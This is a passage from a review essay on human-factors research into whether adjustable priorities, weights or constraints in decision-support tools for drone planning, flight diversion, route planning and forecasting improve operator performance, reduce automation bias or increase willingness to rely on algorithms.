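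Every participant carried out two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. In the second, the operator first had to cover as much ground as possible and then search two particular areas, and the rules of engagement forbade destroying anything during both periods. The next orders put close tracking first, and the last were to destroy all hostile targets. A planner with fixed priorities should perform worst when orders change like this.

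The three groups nevertheless performed about equally well overall. Clare and colleagues found no significant difference in the area searched, the targets found, the time spent tracking them or the number of hostile targets destroyed. With ten people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, so it is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

Some narrower measures did differ between the groups:

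| Measure | Fixed priorities | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of priority changes per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, changing orders | Fewer | Most | Fewer |
| Correct reclassification of unknown targets | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| People who broke the rules of engagement | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-rated performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

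Clare and colleagues measured situation awareness by how accurately operators answered text-message questions about the mission from a simulated command centre, and how accurately they relabelled unknown targets as hostile or friendly using intelligence the centre sent. Operators who could select one priority and those who could combine several both relabelled targets more accurately than those with the fixed planner. Those who could combine priorities also answered the questions most accurately, but one of the two comparisons with the other groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The paper is inconsistent about whether that comparison was with the fixed-planner group or the single-priority group.

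These measures depend partly on whether operators have time to read and act on messages. On two occasions during the mission with changing orders, people who could combine priorities responded faster than those with the fixed planner. In the mission with constant orders, response times did not differ significantly. The groups did not differ in total time spent on tasks or in self-rated workload. The extra control therefore did not overload people, which was a concern for a job with four vehicles and changing orders.

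The better awareness may instead have come from being reminded of the goals. In every group, participants found more targets and relabelled them more accurately when the orders changed than when they stayed the same, and Clare and colleagues suggest that the new orders may have helped by reminding people of their goals. A panel listing five priorities could do the same. If so, a planner that displayed its current goals without letting anyone change them might bring some of the same benefit.

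### The cost of choosing one priority

The group that could select only one priority shows that control can help with one goal while making other mistakes more likely. Its members found the most targets in the first five minutes of the mission with changing orders, when finding targets mattered most. In *Dynamic human-computer collaboration in real-time unmanned vehicle scheduling*, the 2010 thesis on the same experiment, Clare had predicted that aligning the planner's goals with the operator's would reduce the mental steps needed to judge a plan. A planner set only to search should propose plans that need little checking, as long as the orders are only to search.

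Most of the later orders contained several goals, such as tracking targets, saving fuel and then destroying hostile targets. Operators who could select only one goal at a time had to keep switching between them. They changed priorities about every 42 seconds on average, compared with about every 97 seconds for operators who could combine goals. Four of the ten operators in the single-goal group complained in writing about the restriction. The group's early advantage did not lead to a significantly better result over the whole mission.

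Three members of this group destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it. They must have set destroying targets as the planner's priority and then approved a launch, so a single slip with the priorities could not have caused the violation. In their discussion, Clare and colleagues say that inexperience, poor training or poor design could be responsible. In their conclusion they favour design, arguing that constant switching gave people more chances to make a mistake. That is plausible, but there were only three cases, and if three rule-breakers were scattered at random among three groups of ten, all three would end up in the same group about 9% of the time.

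### How far the drone results apply to other systems

This experiment separates control from other features better than NASA's studies do, but not completely. The fixed planner used a different formula, rather than the same five quantities with locked weights, so the groups differed both in who set the priorities and in what the priorities were. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have chosen better weights than the designers had. If so, a better default might have worked as well as adjustable weights. Clare and colleagues also chose the five quantities because these matched the measures by which they would judge participants, which gave the adjustable versions an advantage that a real system might lack.

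The participants could turn priorities on or off but could not set them to values in between, such as 0.3 or 0.7. Clare and colleagues chose this design because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value. The result therefore provides little evidence about sliders like those in the ACFP, where an operator has to judge how many minutes of flying time a better hospital is worth. The simulated sensors also never missed a target or raised a false alarm. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) describes outdoor tests with real vehicles, in which failures and uncertainty affected how well a collaborative scheduling system worked.

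The participants had only about 45 minutes of instruction and practice for a high-pressure task, and some never understood the planner. One person who could combine priorities freely wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Changing five priorities gave that person little control over a planner that also had to account for fuel, distances and which vehicle could go where.

### When fixed weights produced the best plans

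Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues that gave a less favourable result. Six people planned missions for several drones before takeoff. Each search by the software took 20 to 30 seconds, and planning a mission could take up to 15 minutes, so there was much less time pressure than in Clare and colleagues' own study. In some versions of the software, participants could change the weights on five factors: target value, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. The instructions encouraged them to attack valuable targets and finish quickly.

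The version in which nobody could change the weights produced the best plans, as judged by target value and mission time. But participants gave the highest ratings to the version with the most control. They found changing the weights intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more.

One explanation is that control made people plan worse. An operator may lower the weight on mission time to solve one problem and fail to notice that the whole mission now takes much longer. As the airport example showed, an adjustment can shift a ranking in an unexpected direction. People may also stop searching once they have a plan that looks reasonable, and trust it more because they shaped it.

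The other explanation is that the participants cared about something the score didn't measure. In discussions after the experiment, they said they had decided for themselves how much risk to accept and had considered more than time and target value. Forest and colleagues thought this likely explained the result. That is reasonable, although people explaining a choice afterwards may give better reasons than they had at the time.

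An invented example shows how to tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the fixed weights produce plan A, and two participants choose plans B and C:

| Plan | Target value | Time | Chance of losing a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 minutes | 10% |
| B | 92 | 65 minutes | 2% |
| C | 92 | 65 minutes | 12% |

B and C are equally bad on target value and time. But B greatly reduces the chance of losing a drone, so someone who cares about that could sensibly prefer B to A. C is worse than A in every column, so choosing it is a mistake whatever the person's priorities are. Control made the planning worse if most of the participants' plans resembled C, but if most resembled B, the participants were pursuing a goal that the score didn't include. Clare and colleagues don't report which of the two the plans more often resembled.

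Even a plan like B may not justify the control. The commander responsible for the drones and the mission may already have decided how much risk is acceptable. A planner who applies a more cautious standard may be correcting an oversight or ignoring an instruction. This experiment's instructions emphasised value and time, but real instructions seldom list everything that matters.

The scoring method also limits what such an experiment can find. If the software always finds the best plan for its weights, and the fixed weights match the examiner's score exactly, an operator who changes the weights can equal the default score but not beat it. Control can help only where the default differs from what people want, either because the designers chose it badly or because circumstances have changed. For that reason, Clare and colleagues' mission with changing orders was a fairer test, and its lack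 of overall improvement is more informative than the result of the six-person study.

Thomer (2007), an MIT thesis that Clare and colleagues cite for the earlier experiment, describes the outcome more positively. Its summary reports that a design meant to help users judge how much to trust the planner affected their trust, the software's performance and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. It also concludes that operators needed more information about how the software reached its plans. As in NASA's studies, the design combined ways of steering the software with new displays, so the design as a whole could have helped even if changing the weights did harm.

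### Preference and performance

In all these experiments, people tended to favour the version that gave them more control, but measured performance improved little or not at all. Clare and colleagues also describe a planning tool that let users choose and rank the criteria behind its search. It required fewer steps than a more manual method, but performance did not differ significantly. Saving steps is a benefit, but the comparison does not show that letting users rank the criteria was better than leaving them fixed.

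Some of the evidence that operators prefer more control is also weaker than it looks. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators clearly preferred to combine priorities freely, but each participant used only one version of the planner and so could not compare it with the others. The group that could combine priorities freely rated their own performance and confidence higher than the other groups did, but they were no more satisfied with the plans themselves and did no better on the mission measures. NASA's participants used both versions, but the versions differed in several features at once.

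A game experiment gives a cleaner measure of preference, though among people who were not trained operators. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 online participants played with AI partners and could choose one whose behaviour they could adjust, one with a fixed setting or one whose setting they could not see. A statistical model predicted that participants would choose the adjustable partner most of the time in every version of the game. The model accounted for their scores with each partner, which suggests that they valued control for more than the points it earned.

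However, pilots do not always want more control. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed professional pilots two mock-ups of a tool for choosing a diversion airport, using the example of a passenger with a heart attack. One displayed a table of airports and marked information that needed attention, such as a storm on the route. The other let pilots choose criteria, order them by importance and set an acceptable range for each, then ranked the airports accordingly. To save time, it suggested suitable criteria for the emergency.

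The second mock-up gave pilots considerable control over the ranking, but they seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints. They also rejected the idea of working out during an emergency how far to trust the software, and wanted its trustworthiness guaranteed in advance. These findings are preliminary. Only one of the mock-ups recommended an airport, so the pilots may have disliked the recommendation rather than the work of setting it up. Still, the findings of Storath and colleagues give some reason to doubt that operators will welcome every additional setting.

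### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent aviation trials have done little to settle how much control operators should have, because most of them test how well an adviser finds and presents information. Stanford (2026) reports that its engineers tested an AI "copilot" with US Air Force test pilots in a simulator and on a Learjet 25. The copilot uses a language model and works like an advanced search function, quickly finding relevant information during an emergency. Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed its advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but only three pilots took part, and the team cautions that speed is not necessarily a measure of success. Djartov and Würfel (2025) describe DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, which helps pilots choose an airport in an emergency and which pilots found helpful. *Beyond Recommendations* studied 32 professional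 pilots, but it compared recommendations with continuous support during the decision, not adjustable settings with fixed ones.

Air traffic control offers no operational experience to draw on. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers around the world use many support systems, but none of those in operation automates their decisions. The closest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European organisation Eurocontrol that uses hand-written rules of thumb instead of recent AI methods.

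DLR addressed the question more directly with a diversion tool from its NICo project. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, presented at a 2025 congress, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz asked 14 pilots to find alternate airports after malfunctions that left them time to think. In one scenario, a jammed rudder prevented the aircraft from landing in a crosswind above 15 knots. Pilots could set constraints by filtering the airports by crosswind, distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway length and type of approach. The weights behind the ranking stayed equal, unlike those in the NICo prototype that lets pilots change them.

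The pilots, who averaged about 15,600 flying hours, rated the tool favourably overall but liked some functions more than others. They took part by video conference and could not operate the software directly, so Paul and colleagues could learn which filters experienced pilots wanted to use, but not how quickly or accurately pilots would set them in a cockpit.

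## Does control over the settings protect operators from automation bias?

Setting the weights or constraints may make an operator better or worse at spotting a bad recommendation. The engagement hypothesis is that choosing these settings keeps the operator thinking. A pilot who has just raised the weight on medical care has had to consider the patient, the hospitals and the extra flying time, and may notice when the top-ranked airport makes no sense. The ownership hypothesis is that the same pilot will trust the ranking more because it feels like their own conclusion, backed by a computer's calculations.

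The drone experiments provide some evidence of both engagement and ownership. The students relabelled targets more accurately, which suggests engagement, and people in the six-person study placed greater trust in lower-scoring plans, which suggests ownership. Neither result shows how many people would accept a bad recommendation.

### What protection would look like

Operators can avoid bad advice by distrusting all advice, so a fair test has to include good recommendations as well as bad ones. In a hypothetical example, pilots with locked settings accept 90% of good recommendations and 40% of bad ones. Adjustable settings would clearly help if pilots who had them still accepted 90% of the good recommendations but only 20% of the bad. If they accepted 60% of the good and 20% of the bad, the benefit would be doubtful. Out of 100 recommendations, 5 of them bad, they would accept one fewer bad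 recommendation than the pilots with locked settings but reject 28 or 29 more good ones.

The idea that involvement keeps people alert predates slider controls. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which discusses experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, argues that automated flight lets pilots' vigilance decline, while manual flying demands attention and analysis. It infers that pilots who switch off the computer to practise are probably better at monitoring it when it is on. That is plausible, but conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to practise manual flying and to monitor the computer well. Moving a slider is also much less demanding than flying by hand.

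### Three ways to plan a route

The closest thing to a direct test is *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), in which 30 airline pilots used a tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The tool showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated the time and fuel for up to four routes. After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot worked through the same four cases while thinking aloud.

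Ten pilots used each of three versions. In the sketching version, they clicked on points along a route, and the software filled in the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes but never suggested a route. In the constraints version, pilots could also set a destination and maximum levels of turbulence and rain, then ask for the shortest route that met those conditions. In the automatic version, the software had already put a suggested route on the screen when the case began, using default constraints of no turbulence, no rain and the original destination.

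Pilots with the automatic version could still change the constraints or sketch a route, but they saw a suggestion before using either tool. Comparing them with the constraints group therefore shows whether it helps to set the constraints before seeing a suggestion. No group received suggestions based on constraints it could not change, so the comparison does not show whether adjustable constraints are better than locked ones.

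| Pilots, out of 10 | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out routes in more than one direction, case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| The same, case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Chose the computer's route, case 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Chose the computer's poor route, case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If setting constraints made pilots think harder, the constraints group should have explored more than the others. But in every case, fewer pilots in that group than in the sketching group worked out routes in more than one direction. In cases 3 and 4, the constraints group also explored less than the pilots who had received a suggestion at the start. The groups were small, and the same ten people produced all four results in each column, so the pattern could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. Even so, the results don't support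 the engagement hypothesis.

### Where the pilots were looking

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group and nine of ten in the automatic group took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two sketchers took it, and six flew farther north to leave more room. A difference this large would very rarely occur by chance.

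The recordings suggest why. Sketchers had to build the route one leg at a time, and at one point had to decide whether to turn south towards the destination or stay north a little longer. Most zoomed in on the map to choose, where they could see that the southern leg ran close to the forecast storm. Some wondered aloud what would happen "if the system moved further north". Of the 20 pilots who could ask for or received a suggestion, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map and decided it was fine.

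One pilot in the constraints group asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, checked its time and fuel, and accepted it. Layton and colleagues found no sign that he had considered whether the forecast might be wrong. The software had apparently given him what he asked for. Choosing a maximum level of turbulence makes a pilot think about how rough a flight is acceptable, but the weak point in this plan was the forecast. A slider could mislead a dispatcher in the same way, because raising the weight on medical care draws attention to hospitals when the real problem may be an outdated runway report.

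Both the computer's route and the more cautious ones were reasonable in this case, so the pilots who accepted the computer's route made no mistake. Layton and colleagues had not predicted the difference. They admit that they overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast when they designed the case, much as the pilots with the automatic version did.

Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet could pass on either side of a storm, but the southern side had headwinds. Four sketchers went south, compared with at most one pilot in each of the other groups. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the winds. The software included winds in its calculations, so pilots who used its suggestions benefited whether or not they had checked the winds themselves.

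### When the strictest setting gave the worse route

The third case tested how pilots responded to bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered along the route from Cheyenne to San Antonio, some of them too high for the aircraft to fly over. The software treated the forecast as certain. With its default constraints of no turbulence and no rain, it suggested an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms. Storms in Texas can grow quickly, and these two might have merged with the aircraft between them.

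If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the software suggested a western route instead, which Layton and colleagues considered much more reasonable. The default constraints, which were the strictest possible, therefore produced the more dangerous route. Pilots could not directly correct this fault because the software had no constraint for distance from a storm or for doubt about the forecast. They could get the better route by loosening a limit on discomfort, but a pilot worried about storms would be more likely to try to tighten it.

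Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the constraints group and one in the sketching group. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", which means four pilots instead of one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least that large between two groups of ten would still appear about 30% of the time.

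The gap between the constraints and automatic groups is even smaller, at one pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an experiment would need just over 30 pilots per group if the true rates were 10% and 40%, and about 350 per group if they were 30% and 40%. The third case therefore cannot show whether setting constraints first gives pilots a little protection, and its recordings are more informative than its counts.

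### Pilots who checked and still chose badly

Nine of the ten members of the automatic group worked out alternatives in another direction, more than in either other group. This differs from the usual picture of automation bias, in which someone accepts the computer's answer without looking further. Several of them found the better answer, the western route, either by sketching it or by using the settings to change the constraints and get a new suggestion from the software, but they then rejected it.

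They rejected the western route because the map showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible option, so they fell back on the route the computer had suggested first. In effect, they applied their own constraint, no moderate turbulence, to one route. A weighted comparison would have weighed a rough ride against the risk of flying between two severe storms. A pilot in the constraints group also found moderate turbulence on a western route, but he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it and eventually chose to go west.

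One pilot from the automatic group who took the eastern route said afterwards that he would prefer the western one. He evidently knew enough to judge the two routes but did not apply that knowledge while planning. Layton and colleagues therefore call overreliance a shallow label for this behavior. These pilots checked a good deal, but they tested the alternative route more severely than the suggested one.

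This counts against the engagement hypothesis, which predicts that active pilots will be better judges. Moving sliders, asking for new rankings and comparing them would all appear as activity in a log of the software's use. An airline that saw the log might conclude that its dispatchers were thinking for themselves, even if they had used every query to rule out alternatives to the first suggestion.

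The ownership hypothesis does not explain these choices well either. The pilots who changed the constraints and got the western route had more reason to feel that it was theirs, yet they favoured the route based on the default. For them, at least, seeing one route first seems to have mattered more than shaping the other. The experiment did not measure feelings of ownership, so it cannot rule out that such feelings affected the pilots who set constraints and accepted the first result.

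Planning by hand did not guarantee a sound choice either. The pilot who sketched the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He chose each point based on local conditions and never compared the two directions as a whole. Like the pilot in the automatic group, he said afterwards that west was better. Another pilot who planned by hand went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the reasonable western route required.

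### Dispatchers and differences of opinion

*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports a repeat of the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who might be harder to sway than pilots. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith and colleagues, 1997) considers the pilots and dispatchers together. It concludes that an early suggestion from the computer can affect how people assess the situation and compare alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. This suggests that giving operators the final decision is a weak safeguard if they have already seen the computer's answer.

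The fourth case gives a reason to keep the controls anyway. A single storm near Dallas blocked a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north was about three minutes faster and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south, and three kept the original route and flew over the storm. One pilot in the constraints group loosened his limits, got the northern route again, and then went south to be sure of missing the storm.

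Experienced pilots disagreed about how much time and fuel the extra safety was worth, so Layton and colleagues could not say that either side was wrong. They conclude that designers should let people build and compare their own alternatives. This supports giving operators control over priorities, since they may reasonably differ about them. But that control offers little protection against a software error that none of the priorities covers.

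Layton and colleagues propose remedies that would leave the settings unchanged. The software could show its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare the two, or warn when a route passes close to a developing storm. They have doubts about these remedies too, because pilots might compare the routes on offer and miss a better one that the software had not found.

### More explanation, less checking

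Operators have to see what the weights do before they can change them sensibly, and this information may affect their trust even before they make any changes. Sadler and colleagues tested its effect on 12 airline pilots, using a version of the ACFP whose weights the pilots could not change. In each of six scenarios, a pilot at the simulated ground station had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure.

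The researchers varied how much the software explained. At the lowest level, pilots saw the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance. The next level added the estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%, and the highest added the reasons for that estimate. Pilots could look up the underlying weather and airport data at every level. The best available airport offered an 80 to 100% chance of landing on the first attempt for half the aircraft, and a 40 to 65% chance for the rest.

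When the ACFP explained more, pilots trusted it more and agreed with its recommendations more often. They were also less likely to check the airport's weather broadcast or approach charts, or to ask about other airports. Sadler and colleagues take these results as confirmation that explanation helps people rely on automated recommendations.

Whether this increased reliance is good depends on the quality of the recommendations. In this experiment, the recommended airport was always the best one available according to the ACFP's own risk calculation. By that standard, pilots could accept every recommendation without making a mistake, so checking had no benefit. The experiment therefore shows that explanation increases reliance on apparently good advice, but it did not test the effect on reliance on bad advice. If the software had used an outdated runway report, a clear explanation based on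 that report might have made a wrong recommendation more convincing.

Some of the lost checking may also have been unnecessary. If the explanation already mentions a strong crosswind, a pilot has less reason to look it up. But the explanation and the recommendation come from the same data, so reading the explanation is not an independent check on the recommendation. The same problem arises in NASA's later test with adjustable weights, where operators with the table and sliders tended to spend less time on other displays.

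More reassuringly, pilots checked and explored more when the stated risk was high, so they did not treat every recommendation alike. But a high stated risk is itself a warning from the software. The harder case is a recommendation that looks safe because the software has missed something, as the eastern route in Texas did.

### Help that comes before the recommendation

If seeing an answer early is the main problem, a system could help pilots think before it recommends anything. *Beyond Recommendations* compares this kind of help with recommendations. It distinguishes backward reasoning, in which a pilot starts from the recommended airport and works back to the facts, from forward reasoning, which starts from the situation. Many airlines teach pilots a forward sequence called FOR-DEC (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). The dash marks a pause for reflection before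 the decision.

Four pilots first tested the scenarios, then 32 others made a series of diversion decisions. One version of the software recommended up to three airports after the pilot had selected the type of emergency. Another gave continuous support. During normal flight it marked possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, and in an emergency it adjusted these hints without recommending an airport. A third version combined the two, and a fourth had no AI.

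The version with recommendations let pilots edit the criteria behind them, such as the fuel remaining on arrival. None of the other three versions was otherwise identical but had locked criteria, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of editing them.

The researchers expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance but slow pilots down, and expected combining it with recommendations to give the benefits of both. In their summary, they report that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, that pilots accepted it better, and that decisions were faster when it came with recommendations. They do not list reduced over-reliance among the findings there, and they warn that the support for forward reasoning can be disrupted. Pilots' comments suggested that tools should focus more on helping them gather information quickly and less on recommending an airport.

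This distinction also applies to sliders. A dispatcher who sets the weights before seeing any airports has to decide what matters in this emergency, which is forward reasoning. One who sees the ranking first and then adjusts the weights until it looks right is reasoning backward. The ACFP's plays produce a ranking from preset weights, so operators can adjust the weights only after seeing an answer. Asking for the weights first would avoid that but take some time. It might not be enough, since members of Layton and colleagues' constraints group set their terms first and still accepted the computer's route in the first case as often as the automatic group did.

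A more forceful method is to make people commit to their own decision before they see the computer's. In its review of earlier research, *Beyond Recommendations* reports that such measures, including enforced waiting times, reduce over-reliance but make systems less pleasant to use. They also leave people without help while they form their own view, which is a serious drawback if a pilot has a fire on board. Most of this research used simple tasks and people without professional training. The same review describes an experiment with interactive explanations, which the designers hoped would make people think harder, but they did not reduce over-reliance. This is only indirect evidence about sliders, but it is another case in which giving people something to manipulate failed to make them more critical.

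Hints can create another bias if operators assume that anything unmarked is fine. *Beyond Recommendations* describes a medical tool that deals with this through its threshold for marking parts of an image that may contain a tumour. The tool doesn't show pathologists how likely each marked area is to contain one. Its designers set the threshold to miss as few tumours as possible, even though this produces more false leads. If the pathologist finds no tumour in the marked areas, the rest of the image is probably clear too. A user who raised the threshold to save time would see fewer marks and could no longer safely assume this.

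## Are people more willing to use a system they can adjust?

Recommendation systems can fail because people trust them too much, which is called automation bias, or because people ignore them. Adjustable settings might make people less likely to ignore a system, even if they don't make operators more critical of its recommendations. A slightly worse system can lead to better decisions than a better one if people are more willing to follow it.

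Suppose, with invented numbers, that dispatchers working alone choose the best airport in 70 of 100 diversions, while a tool with locked settings ranks it first in 90. If they follow the tool 40% of the time, they choose the best airport in 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78 cases. If they can change the settings, some of their changes are mistakes, so the tool ranks the best airport first in only 85 cases, but they follow it 80% of the time. They then choose the best airport in 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 70 = 82 cases. If they kept following it at that rate, the adjustable tool would lead to better results than the locked one as long as it ranked the best airport first in more than 80 cases.

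The result depends on how often people ignore the locked tool. If dispatchers followed it 90% of the time, they would choose the best airport in 88 cases, and the adjustable tool could not match that even if they always followed it. The calculation also assumes that people reject advice at random. A dispatcher who mostly rejects bad recommendations loses little by occasionally ignoring the tool.

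### Small changes to a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that algorithm aversion appeared once people had seen an algorithm make mistakes. Most people who knew nothing about its performance were willing to rely on it entirely. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same researchers, then tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers.

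In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model used the same nine facts, and the researchers told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then had to choose once, for all 20 students, whether to use the model or only their own forecasts. If they chose the model, some could not change its forecasts, some could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and some could replace any 10 of the 20. A fourth group did not have to choose; its members saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as they liked.

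The second study gave the same task to 816 people online and varied the limit on changes. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also describes a study in which 1,040 people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. The table shows how many people chose the model in each study.

| Task | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Maths ranks, laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles each), 73% (any change to 10 forecasts) |
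| Maths ranks, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks each), 77% (any change to 10 forecasts) |

The size of the allowed adjustment barely mattered. The share of people choosing the model was only three points lower when the limit was 2 percentiles instead of 10, a difference chance could easily explain. A change of 2 percentiles is tiny for a model that is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and people with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result without caring much how large it was. Dietvorst and colleagues note that a limit of 1 percentile or of 20 might have produced a different result.

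People may be more willing to use forecasts they can adjust because they dislike committing to any imperfect adviser they cannot correct, whether it is a model or a person. In a further experiment, the option to move forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's forecasts from 46% to 69% and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%.

### Whether the forecasts improved

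In both maths studies, the groups that could change the model's forecasts made significantly smaller errors than the group that could not. This was because more people in those groups used the model, not because they were better at forecasting. Many made the model's forecasts worse by changing them, but not by enough to cancel the gain from using it.

Higher use does not guarantee more accurate forecasts. In the airline study, people who could replace 10 of the model's forecasts chose the model far more often than those who could change nothing, yet the two groups' errors were about the same. Some of the people who could replace forecasts made large changes, and those who turned the model down forecast especially badly.

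The third study in the published paper tested what happens after people have used the model and learned how well they did. In the first round, 818 people online each made 10 forecasts using a method the researchers assigned. Those who had to accept the model's forecasts were less satisfied than those who could change them, but their errors were significantly smaller than those of people who could change the forecasts freely. Everyone then chose a method for the second round.

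| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, changed freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Participants chose their own methods, so some of these differences may reflect differences between the people who chose each one. Still, forecasts with limited changes did about as well as those with no changes, and both did much better than forecasts people made alone.

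People who had been able to change the forecasts in the first round were also more likely to choose the unchanged model in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those who had not). Having had control may have made them more willing to rely on the model alone. Another possible explanation is that they had received feedback on forecasts they had helped to make, while the others had made none and may have overrated their own ability.

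A newer experiment produced a similar result with a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people online to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The share of participants who chose to use a model's forecasts was 51% when they could not change them and 74% when they could change each one by up to 50 bicycles. The average error was 128 bicycles with no changes allowed, 110 with limited changes and 100 for a group that saw every forecast and could change it freely.

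The model was off by only about 80 bicycles on average, so all three groups would probably have done better by accepting every forecast. On tasks like these, control improves accuracy only because people otherwise refuse to use the model. A company that could persuade its staff to accept the forecasts unchanged would do even better, although Dietvorst and colleagues warn that forcing employees to do so may make them dissatisfied or lead them to push for a change.

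Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation could replace control. Half the participants saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected the forecast. Among those who had to choose, 64% of people who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the NASA experiment on explanations, pilots relied more on the software when it explained more, but they received reasons for each recommendation. Bohlen and colleagues' participants saw general graphs before they began and may not have studied them.

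### Changing the answer and changing the process

All these participants changed the model's answers, which in a diversion tool would be an override. A pilot who moves a slider instead changes how the system reaches its answer. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared these two kinds of control. They call a say in how people use a model's predictions "outcome control", and a say in how engineers build the model "process control". They recruited participants on two online platforms, who could have either kind or both.

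Cheng and Chouldechova only partly confirmed that outcome control makes people more willing to use an algorithm, and they report difficulties in reproducing the earlier findings. Process control made people more willing to use the model when they could choose the training algorithm, which is the procedure that builds a model from past data, but not when they could change which factors the model used. Having both outcome and process control did not reduce aversion more than having just one of them.

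Setting weights is a form of process control. It is more like changing the factors than choosing a training algorithm, because giving a factor a weight of 0 removes it. The finding about combined control may matter even more, because an operator who can override every recommendation already has outcome control. If process control adds nothing to that, weight sliders will not make operators more willing to use the system, though they may have other benefits.

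A 2021 laboratory experiment in Germany directly tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust one of its weights. In the experiment, 157 students forecast a share price and could use an algorithm based on four factors. With no control over it, 44% chose the algorithm. This rose to 58% when they could change the weight on one factor, investor sentiment, and to 69% when they could instead move the forecast itself by up to €5. Only the increase to 69% was statistically significant, but with just over 50 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of adjusting the weight. Students were also told that sentiment had only a moderate influence on the price, and more of them might have chosen the algorithm if they could have adjusted the most important factor.

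An operator's slider also differs from these controls because the operator can watch the ranking change and keep adjusting. Someone who moves the weights until a preferred airport comes first is controlling the outcome as well as the process. That might make sliders more attractive than the experiments suggest, but it would be worrying if operators liked them because they could get the recommendation they already wanted.

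Field evidence is more favourable to process control. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi describes an experiment at a Japanese drinks vending machine business, where an algorithm advised workers on which products to stock. The workers were generally reluctant to follow it, but became more willing once it included their own sales forecasts. Changing the algorithm's inputs in Cheng and Chouldechova's experiment had no effect. The results may differ because the vending machine workers knew their machines and customers and could add information the algorithm lacked, while online participants choosing from a list of factors probably could not.

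*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews research on business forecasting and finds similar benefits. Letting forecasters choose a model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter the result afterwards. They do not always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. If the same holds for diversion tools, operators might sometimes adjust the weights instead of overriding a recommendation, though this option might not persuade those who ignore the tool to start using it.

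### The cost in accuracy

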